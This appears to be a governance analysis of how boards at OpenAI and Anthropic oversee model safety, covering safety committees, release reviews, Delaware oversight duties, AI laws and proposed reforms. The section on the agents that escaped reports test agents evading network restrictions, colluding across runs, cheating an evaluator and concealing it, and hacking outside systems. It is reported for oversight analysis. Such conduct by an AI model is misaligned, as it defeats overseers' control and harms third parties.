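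In November OpenAI added more checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The directors could in principle step in at any of these reviews, long before they face pressure to meet a launch date. It is unclear whether the results go to the SSC.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

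OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and made CEO Sam Altman a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent board committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). OpenAI said at the time that the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model.

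The October 2025 restructuring gave the committee more power. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore decide that a threshold is too lenient, as well as check whether managers applied it correctly.

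OpenAI's critics are less sure how effective this is. Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions. A power to halt a release is weaker than a right to approve one, because managers who don't need approval can go ahead without waiting for an answer unless the committee's members object in time.

At Harrow, the imaginary lab, the flawed safety report arrived a weekend before the planned release. A committee with a right of approval could take a month to read it, but a committee that could only halt a release would have to do so before knowing whether anything was wrong. Its members could halt every release until they had finished reading, but four part-time directors would need a lot of confidence to do that to a company with billions of dollars of computing power waiting.

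It is unclear whether the SSC has ever used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential.

### A release at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the company's rules for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use (Sharma, 2026, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

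The main document that reaches the directors is the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff can use. Company experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to develop or release based on it. They do not have to send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have made their decision, which they must send too.

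Sending the criticism to the board is a strength of the policy because directors without a background in AI may not be able to find a flaw in a test, but they can see that an expert inside the company objected and ask how managers answered.

The timing is a weakness, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers Mythos 5, which the company launched in June. When Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy doesn't require it to send that analysis to the board first. Directors presumably hear about big releases earlier, since two of them run the company, but the outside directors then depend on those two for the information.

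The exception is a decision that relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might argue that releasing a dangerous model would add little danger because rivals' models can already do the same things. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The trustees normally influence a release only through the directors they elect, but here they can refuse approval directly.

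This safeguard depends on managers recognising the danger. Under Anthropic's rules, a report like Harrow's, which wrongly found the model safe, would not need the directors' approval, because managers who think a model is safe have no reason to compare it with rivals' models. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether the argument about rivals played a "major" role. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which covers the February 2026 version, describes a lower threshold, under which the board and Trust must approve a decision partly based on marginal risk. That may be a loose summary rather than a change in the rule.

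February's rewrite also made the directors' job harder. Anthropic had previously committed to safeguards that would bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that it can't make that promise by itself, because if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A director could check fairly easily whether a required safeguard was in place. It is much harder to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, as Anthropic must now do in its Risk Reports.

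### Anthropic's committee and the Trust's access

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell when the company filed to go public, KSL reports. Sharma says the committee's role is to help oversee the safety and security of models. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives formal powers to the full board and the Trust, but no separate role to the committee. If Narasimhan and Liddell wanted to stop a release and the chief executive disagreed, they would need at least two more directors to vote with them at a meeting of all seven.

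The Trust has gained better access to information. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees have been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. It must also brief them regularly. External review partly makes up for the trustees' lack of technical knowledge, because they can get a second opinion from someone with no financial interest in the company.

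For now, Anthropic's directors and trustees may have to form a view of the report before they see the reviewers' comments. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the full review finished before the directors and trustees look at the report.

Sharma asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between managers, the board and the Trust. The directors' votes and the Trust's power to replace some of them could eventually settle it, but both are slow when the release is a week away. After release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with it.

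### How twelve companies' policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies using 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, supported by quotations and reasons.

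Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. Several of the researchers also wrote the risk management framework used as the benchmark, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow the researchers' own advice.

Of the twelve companies rated on board-level oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, where the median was zero. On paper, Anthropic relied less than OpenAI on directors to check its managers, and more on one of the managers. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

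Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had made written commitments, not how good those commitments were, and they warn that the commitments may not match what a company does. OpenAI's 90% therefore shows that its policy described a board committee with a role in safety decisions, but not that the committee received the right information. OpenAI's worst known safety incident began about five months later.

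Both companies have changed their rules since the assessment. Anthropic's policy now requires the board and the Trust to approve some Risk Reports, and its board has a safety and risk committee, so it would probably score higher on board oversight. OpenAI has added the reviews it announced in November and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules and uses alongside the Preparedness Framework.

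But Stelling and colleagues also criticised companies that measure their risk against competitors', because all of them could then lower their standards together. Anthropic's board and Trust now have a formal vote only on reports that depend heavily on this kind of comparison. The directors could use that vote to resist lower standards, or they could approve them gradually, over successive releases.

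### The agents that escaped at OpenAI

The incidents of 2026 are a better test of what directors can see. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around the restrictions on their network access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used, they built another within days of the tests restarting.

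The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

It is unclear when OpenAI's directors heard about the traffic that engineers noticed in May or the July audit that revealed its significance, or how they responded. They must have known by late July, because OpenAI had made the incident public by the time Anthropic reported similar cases that month.

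Earlier notice might not have helped. If directors had asked in June for a list of every unexplained network event, they would probably have received the May traffic along with many harmless events, and even the engineers had not seen why that traffic mattered. Kolter was the only AI researcher on the SSC at that point. An internal audit team that investigated such events and reported to the committee might have found the pattern sooner, but so might a better security team reporting to managers.

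The SSC's power to halt a release would not have stopped the agents either, because they escaped during testing, before any release. The committee would have needed its broader power to require changes in safety procedures, and it could have used that power only if it knew the existing procedures were failing.

Anthropic's managers also learned of their problems late, and apparently nobody had looked for them until after OpenAI's disclosure. The company then searched about 141,000 records of its past tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

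### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following months. In August it paused a major training run over security risks, then resumed each part once it met stricter standards. Some Astra training qualified quickly, but a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

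It is unclear whether the SSC ordered either pause, advised on it or heard about it afterwards. If the committee ordered the September pause, that would be the best evidence so far that directors at a frontier lab can stop dangerous work. A decision by managers would show that they were willing to stop, but not that the directors could have made them.

Directors act too slowly to stop an AI agent in the middle of an attack. OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Directors can make sure that such a system exists and that someone has tested it.

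They are in a much better position to decide when work should restart. The agents aren't running during a pause, so directors have time to read the evidence and question the people who wrote it. On 28 September, while its training was still on hold, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). A document like this would give the SSC something specific to approve or reject. OpenAI admits that its documents aren't yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It is unclear whether the committee saw one before training resumed on 1 October.

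Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Dario Amodei said the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, which was meant to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety". The first phase of training will now start in January at the earliest (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

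The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down even with new shareholders watching. The board's part in the decision is unclear, so the delay is weak evidence about the board. The chief executive had already argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), so nobody had to overrule him. A delay that the directors wanted and he opposed would be a harder test of the board.

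### The dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI has since invited to work inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

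Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute matters to the board either way. OpenAI's employees were already wary of approaching directors in 2023, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, staff may also be slower to take a concern to the SSC. The committee has reason to review the dismissals itself, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because otherwise the only people judging the researchers are managers they had criticised. It is unclear whether the committee has done so.

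Anthropic has written down more of its process for handling concerns. Employees can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates that include reports the company could not confirm. Managers must tell the board promptly if they confirm a breach that creates a serious safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a director. The policy doesn't require this director to be independent, and two of Anthropic's directors are executives.

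These rules might not have brought something like OpenAI's May traffic to the board, because an engineer who sees strange network activity and doesn't recognise its importance has no breach to report.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

The table compares the main powers at the two companies with what is publicly known about their use.

| Power | Who holds it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates | Routine |
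| Require safety changes or halt a release | OpenAI's SSC | None known; its chair declined to say in 2025 |
| Decide on a Risk Report and the plans that follow | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Routine |
| Approve or reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Anthropic's board and the Trust | None known |
| Ask for an external review of a Risk Report | The Trust | None known |
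| Pause or delay training | Managers at both companies, whom their boards can overrule | OpenAI in August and September 2026, Anthropic in November; the directors' part is unclear |

A committee's power to stop a release can work without being used, because managers who expect the SSC to halt an unsafe model may fix it before the committee sees it. Rosenbacke and colleagues are therefore a little too strict when they argue that a power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used it or tested it. However, the public record would look the same if the committee were too timid to halt anything.

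Confidentiality makes the two hard to tell apart. The SSC has good reasons for some secrecy, because its papers may describe security flaws and managers may speak more freely in private. But one of its members, Paul Christiano, has set a standard that requires more openness. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

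Rosenbacke and colleagues don't think the number of halted releases is a good measure of a committee. They would rather count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. A committee that persuaded managers to fix ten releases without halting any would be doing better than one that halted one release and missed the problems in the other nine.

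## What does the law require of these boards?

Delaware courts rarely punish directors for a bad decision, but they can hold them personally liable for making no real effort to learn about a central danger.

### The duty of oversight

This duty is usually called the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company whose shareholders' lawsuit led to a landmark ruling in 1996. *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware court decision, sets out the test. Shareholders must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In both cases the directors must have known that they were failing in their duty, not merely have been careless.

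The judge in the Caremark case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. It is hard to prove what directors knew, and a disaster is not enough to prove it. Courts routinely reject the argument that because something illegal happened, the board must have known its controls were weak. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to sue, and directors seldom choose to sue themselves. To take over the claim, shareholders must give specific facts at the start of the case showing that most of the directors can't be trusted with that decision, for instance because they would probably be liable.

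In *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A lower court had dismissed the claim, reasoning that it was really about how well Blue Bell's controls had worked. The Supreme Court disagreed. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no process for discussing food safety and no requirement that managers report on it. Managers received warnings that never reached the directors.

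The Supreme Court also doubted that one director could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. The director, a retired finance chief, owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. Delaware judges can therefore consider personal ties that Nasdaq's list of disqualifying relationships leaves out.

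Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. The judge, Morgan Zurn, let most of it proceed. No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but focused on finance, and after the first crash it discussed the accident only briefly, within five-minute slots. The chief executive chose what to tell the directors and told them the plane was safe. In February 2019 they voted to delay their own investigation. Boeing's compliance with aviation rules was no defence, because it didn't show that the directors were monitoring safety themselves.

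Zurn was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed the shareholders' detailed allegations were true. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Their insurers paid Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring separate lawsuits.

Both rulings let directors design their own reporting systems, as long as they genuinely try. Directors must also use the systems they set up. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* cites a recent ruling about the credit bureau TransUnion as a warning to boards that set up reporting and then don't follow up on what they learn.

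### How the test might apply to an AI lab

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. Courts expect more rigorous oversight of "mission-critical" risks, but *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* (Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics) finds no clear test for which risks qualify. The safety of a frontier lab's models seems as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

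The duty covers little, as the three boards at Harrow, the imaginary lab, show. Each approved a release despite a flawed safety report. The busy researchers didn't finish reading the report, but one unread report isn't a systematic failure. The retired judges didn't understand the flaw, but they clearly tried, since they read every page. Only the researchers who owned shares would face a serious risk of liability, because they found the flaw and left it for the next version. Even then, a shareholder would have to prove bad faith. The duty therefore applies more readily to directors who ignore a warning than to those who lack the expertise or time to notice one.

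OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety committee and a written process that can bring risks to their directors, unlike Boeing before the crashes. A court would probably count OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as part of the company's board oversight because the committee's chair attends the company's board meetings, though a shareholder might object that the committee belongs to the Foundation's board.

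Ignoring a warning is a greater legal danger for these directors. By late July 2026, OpenAI's directors must have known that AI agents had escaped from the company's tests. If they had done nothing before another model reached the internet in September, shareholders would have had a much better case. But OpenAI paused a major training run in August to improve security, which would help the directors' defence even if managers ordered the pause.

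Most successful claims have involved legal compliance. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* contrasts them with a shareholder claim involving the software company SolarWinds. Hackers had used the company's product to enter thousands of customers' networks. The courts dismissed the claim because the shareholders hadn't given specific facts showing bad faith. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless the directors ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law.

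Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Before then, a lab's directors could have argued that following a voluntary safety policy was a business matter. That is now harder to argue, because a lab that violates its own framework may be breaking the law.

The duty also protects the company, not the public. Suppose criminals use Harrow's model in an attack that costs hospitals $5 billion, and Harrow's only loss is a $20 million contract. A successful oversight claim would recover about $20 million for Harrow. The hospitals would need another legal basis to sue.

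High turnover may protect directors too. Courts look at the board in office at the time shareholders sue, and new directors aren't liable for failures that happened before they joined. Two of Anthropic's four outside directors joined in 2026, so a claim about events in 2025 might not expose most of the board to liability.

### Who can enforce a public benefit?

Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's operating company, can easily satisfy their duty to balance profit against the public good. Under Delaware law, they meet it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. If they fail, they usually owe no damages unless they had a conflict of interest, so a plaintiff could mainly hope for a court order.

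Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances profit against other interests, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, so 2% would have been worth about $10 billion. Few investors own that much, and those who do have little reason to sue for more caution at the expense of profit.

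Anthropic's listing made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, since a small pension fund or a group of campaigners could buy $2 million of shares. They would normally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision they objected to, and they would need to know about that decision. A PBC has to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its shareholders. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much.

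*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. This may be too broad, because Anthropic announced a costly training delay eleven days after the report came out. But nobody could easily have forced Anthropic to delay training.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

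State attorneys general enforce a charity's duties on behalf of the public. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement. Delaware's attorney general issued a "Statement of No Objection", and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its conditions.

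| Subject | California's agreement | Delaware's conditions, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board | The SSC's chair and, within a year, at least one other "current" director | At least two within a year, including the SSC's chair |
| Independence | A majority of the company's board, and every member of its three main committees | Not listed |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission | The same |
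| The SSC | Can halt a release, and gets an "effective approval right" by contract | Can halt a release |
| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before the Foundation consents to certain major changes | Advance notice of significant governance changes |
| Meetings | Company executives quarterly, Foundation directors twice a year | Not listed |
| Duration | Until both sides agree in writing to end it | Not listed |
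| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | Not listed |

The biggest legal difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is how their directors must treat profit in safety decisions. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit against danger when they consider a release, but a rule in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the company's charter, requires its directors to ignore profit on any safety or security issue. The directors may disagree about which issues the rule covers. For example, a decision on how much computing power to give safety researchers concerns both safety and money. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

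The SSC's "effective approval right" is hard to interpret. The California Attorney General's agreement ties it to the committee's practice before the restructuring, and the full details are in private documents. OpenAI's published safety framework lets managers release a model without waiting for the committee. Either the private documents add a step missing from the framework, or the right is only a power to object before a release.

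The agreements also help explain the conflicting accounts of who can remove the company's directors. Both give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but neither uses that word for the power to remove them. That wording is consistent with the campaign's finding that shareholders can also remove some directors.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met Delaware's condition on directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. It also met California's condition if "current" means someone serving when the year ended. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI needed to take an existing director off the company's board, and it seems not to have done so.

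California's agreement has no end date, but the Foundation's main powers last only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N. The Foundation's board may give those shares up, and at least nine of its directors appear to also sit on the company's board. The attorney general must get 21 days' notice, which allows time to go to court but gives no veto, before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the shares' rights.

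Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, which sets no fines. An employee or member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to the attorney general but probably can't sue to enforce it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could act if the SSC failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But they would first have to learn of the failure, probably from OpenAI. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the major changes that require notice. Under the agreement, the company's own compliance officer also helps train the shared directors to put the mission first.

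### Rules for AI developers

The European Union comes closest to telling AI companies what their boards should do. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

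Companies that follow the safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk. They can give it to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. They must also name executives to manage the risks and someone to check that the process works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, but the code doesn't specify how many hours or staff are enough, or what the committee's members must know.

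California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "internal governance practices" for making sure staff follow it. A company could meet this requirement by describing a process that barely involves the board. The law also requires companies to report severe incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, TechBriefly (2025) reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

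Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with a director accused in it. If directors ignore a warning they receive this way, shareholders may find it easier to prove that the directors knew about the problem. But if reports are shared only quarterly, a warning about a model could easily reach directors after its release.

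New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, so it too mainly requires companies to describe their governance and lets them choose their own directors.

Three proposals in Congress would go further on safety testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes each as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

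None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe concerns who sits on a board or what it must approve. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closest. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have made the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors to judge their safety frameworks and governance practices. The revised bill still relies on independent assessors, who could criticise a weak board if they still judge governance practices. The "meaningful human oversight" mentioned in the SAFE AI Act refers to people supervising AI development, not directors supervising managers.

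The SAFE AI Act could still change directors' incentives, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If a Harrow agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, Harrow might have to pay for the damage. The hospital's loss would then become Harrow's. Directors already have a duty to protect the company, and shareholders can sue over its losses. The Act would have a limited effect on incentives to prevent a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

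### What no current rule demands

Neither Delaware law nor any of the AI rules in force requires a frontier lab to have a director who understands AI. By contrast, Nasdaq requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be able to read financial statements, and at least one to have experience in finance or accounting, so Anthropic needs a director with that experience.

A lawsuit can lead to a requirement for expertise on a single company's board. In the settlement over the 737 MAX, Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. It did so only after 346 people had died in crashes, and nobody had to show that the board's missing expertise had caused them.

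The law also doesn't require directors to work a minimum number of hours or have their own staff, and Anthropic broke no general rule by leaving a board seat empty for months. No general law requires a lab to get its board's approval before releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's SSC may have the right to approve such releases under the company's agreement with California. Anthropic's policy, which the company can rewrite, requires board approval only for certain risk reports.

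## Which reforms have been proposed, and what would each change?

Some proposals for stronger boards would cost a lab little more than what it earns in an hour. Others would need new laws, or founders and managers willing to give up some control.

### A risk committee with technical members

Large American banks must have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. A lab could adopt a similar rule requiring at least one AI researcher. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that labs should copy established practices from other industries instead of reinventing them, and lists a board risk committee among the practices labs lacked.

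Two of the four members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are AI researchers, but neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee is. Anthropic could add one researcher or, better, two who could check each other. The committee would also need written rules on what managers must send it and when, because even an expert can't find flaws in reports the committee hasn't received.

The main difficulty with a safety committee is finding suitable experts, because many work for a rival or own shares in a lab. The other directors might also stop thinking about safety once the committee handles it. To limit this, the committee could send the full board its disagreements as well as its recommendations.

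### Internal audit

Schuett bases his main proposal on a system that most listed companies use. Research and product teams manage the risks they create, and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. A chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how reliable that estimate is.

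At a lab, the auditors could ask which dangerous abilities the company had decided not to test for, and why. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge optimistic interpretations, and interview staff to find out whether teams follow the company's safety framework or merely meet its formal requirements. Schuett suggests that they also take reports from whistleblowers, who may trust auditors more than they trust managers. This would mainly improve directors' capacity, and also make them less dependent on managers for information.

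Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow a lab down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that needed weeks or months more to fix. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing, and when he wrote, nobody had developed audit methods for frontier models.

Internal auditors can fail to challenge managers enough, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. Schuett therefore proposes also using outside evaluators, and hiring both auditors who can learn about AI and AI specialists who can learn auditing. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, though they cover ordinary companies. Internal audit is still worth trying at a lab, because auditors can notice problems that no director would think to ask about, such as testers giving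 a model only one attempt at each task.

No frontier lab seemed to have an internal audit team when Schuett revised his paper in 2024. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, does not. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, but a team that focuses on accounts and legal compliance would do little to improve oversight of models.

### Staff who answer to the directors

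The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon have proposed "Board 3.0", in which some directors would spend much more time on the company and have analysts to support them, as directors at firms owned by private equity often do. They designed it to help boards judge business strategy, but a lab could also use it for safety.

Ten analysts each working 2,000 hours a year would provide 20,000 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 from Anthropic's four outside directors. At $1 million each, the analysts would cost $10 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about 80 minutes at its third-quarter rate. Unlike auditors, who usually follow a plan agreed in advance, the analysts could spend a weekend on whatever the directors needed to understand by Monday.

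Managers might see the analysts as a rival management team and become more guarded with the board. Directors can reduce this risk by giving the analysts no authority over the business but a guaranteed right to see documents and question staff. Directors would also need to hire the analysts themselves and fix the budget for several years, so that managers couldn't cut it after an awkward report. OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced anything like this.

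### Publishing the Trust's agreement

Anthropic could publish the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was still private in October 2026, along with the related voting agreement. These documents could show who can remove trustees, who can dissolve the Trust and whose approval the Trust needs to fill one of its four board seats. People assessing the Trust's independence have to guess at some of these answers. OpenAI could publish the documents that define the SSC's "effective approval right".

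Publishing the Trust's terms would have almost no downside, even if Anthropic objects that it would show a hostile investor where the Trust is weakest. The founders and large investors who could exploit a weakness probably know the terms already, so secrecy mainly keeps employees, small shareholders and the public from noticing it. The company could still withhold personal or security details.

### Publishing who decides

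Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish who can stop a dangerous decision, in a form others can check. Each lab would have to name a person rather than a committee, give the date the arrangement took effect, and report figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would also have to show that someone had used the power to stop a system, or had tested that power in front of an independent observer, or admit that neither had happened.

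Harrow, the imaginary lab, might publish this statement:

> Since 1 March, Ana Ruiz, who chairs the risk committee, has been able to halt any release. She has not done so, but she tested the procedure on 14 May with an outside evaluator present, and it took three hours. Last quarter we recorded 40 major decisions. Staff challenged 12 of them, and we changed five.

The lab would back the statement with a record of each decision, written before anyone acted on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the lab could still reverse the decision. The lab would publish only a summary, leaving out the objectors' names to protect junior staff.

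Rosenbacke and colleagues also want labs to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A lab would commit in advance to finishing certain checks before its next big step. Directors could use these figures to see whether checking was falling behind, although a long review can still be poor.

The proposal mainly strengthens independence, because a manager who overrules a warning can't later blame a committee for the decision. It could also save directors time by showing them which decisions staff disputed. A lab could adopt it on its own, without revealing technical secrets or agreeing to slow down.

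But naming people may make them choose whatever is easiest to defend. For example, surgeons whose patient death rates are public may refuse the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that reviewers should judge whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered objections, not whether the decision turned out well. They admit that this only reduces the problem and expect labs to game the figures. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if labs adopted it. No lab is known to have published a full answer in this form.

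### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has begun giving staff from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto what these six evaluators publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). They have expertise that Anthropic's outside directors lack, and they can study the company full time.

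The right to publish has limits. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and describe them in general terms, so readers know how much they have to take on trust but still can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's directors could ask to see everything, but it is unclear whether METR can take a concern to them without going through managers.

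OpenAI chose four outside assessors in November 2026, each with a different task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far that uses reinforcement learning.
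- **Goodfire** will examine what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception.

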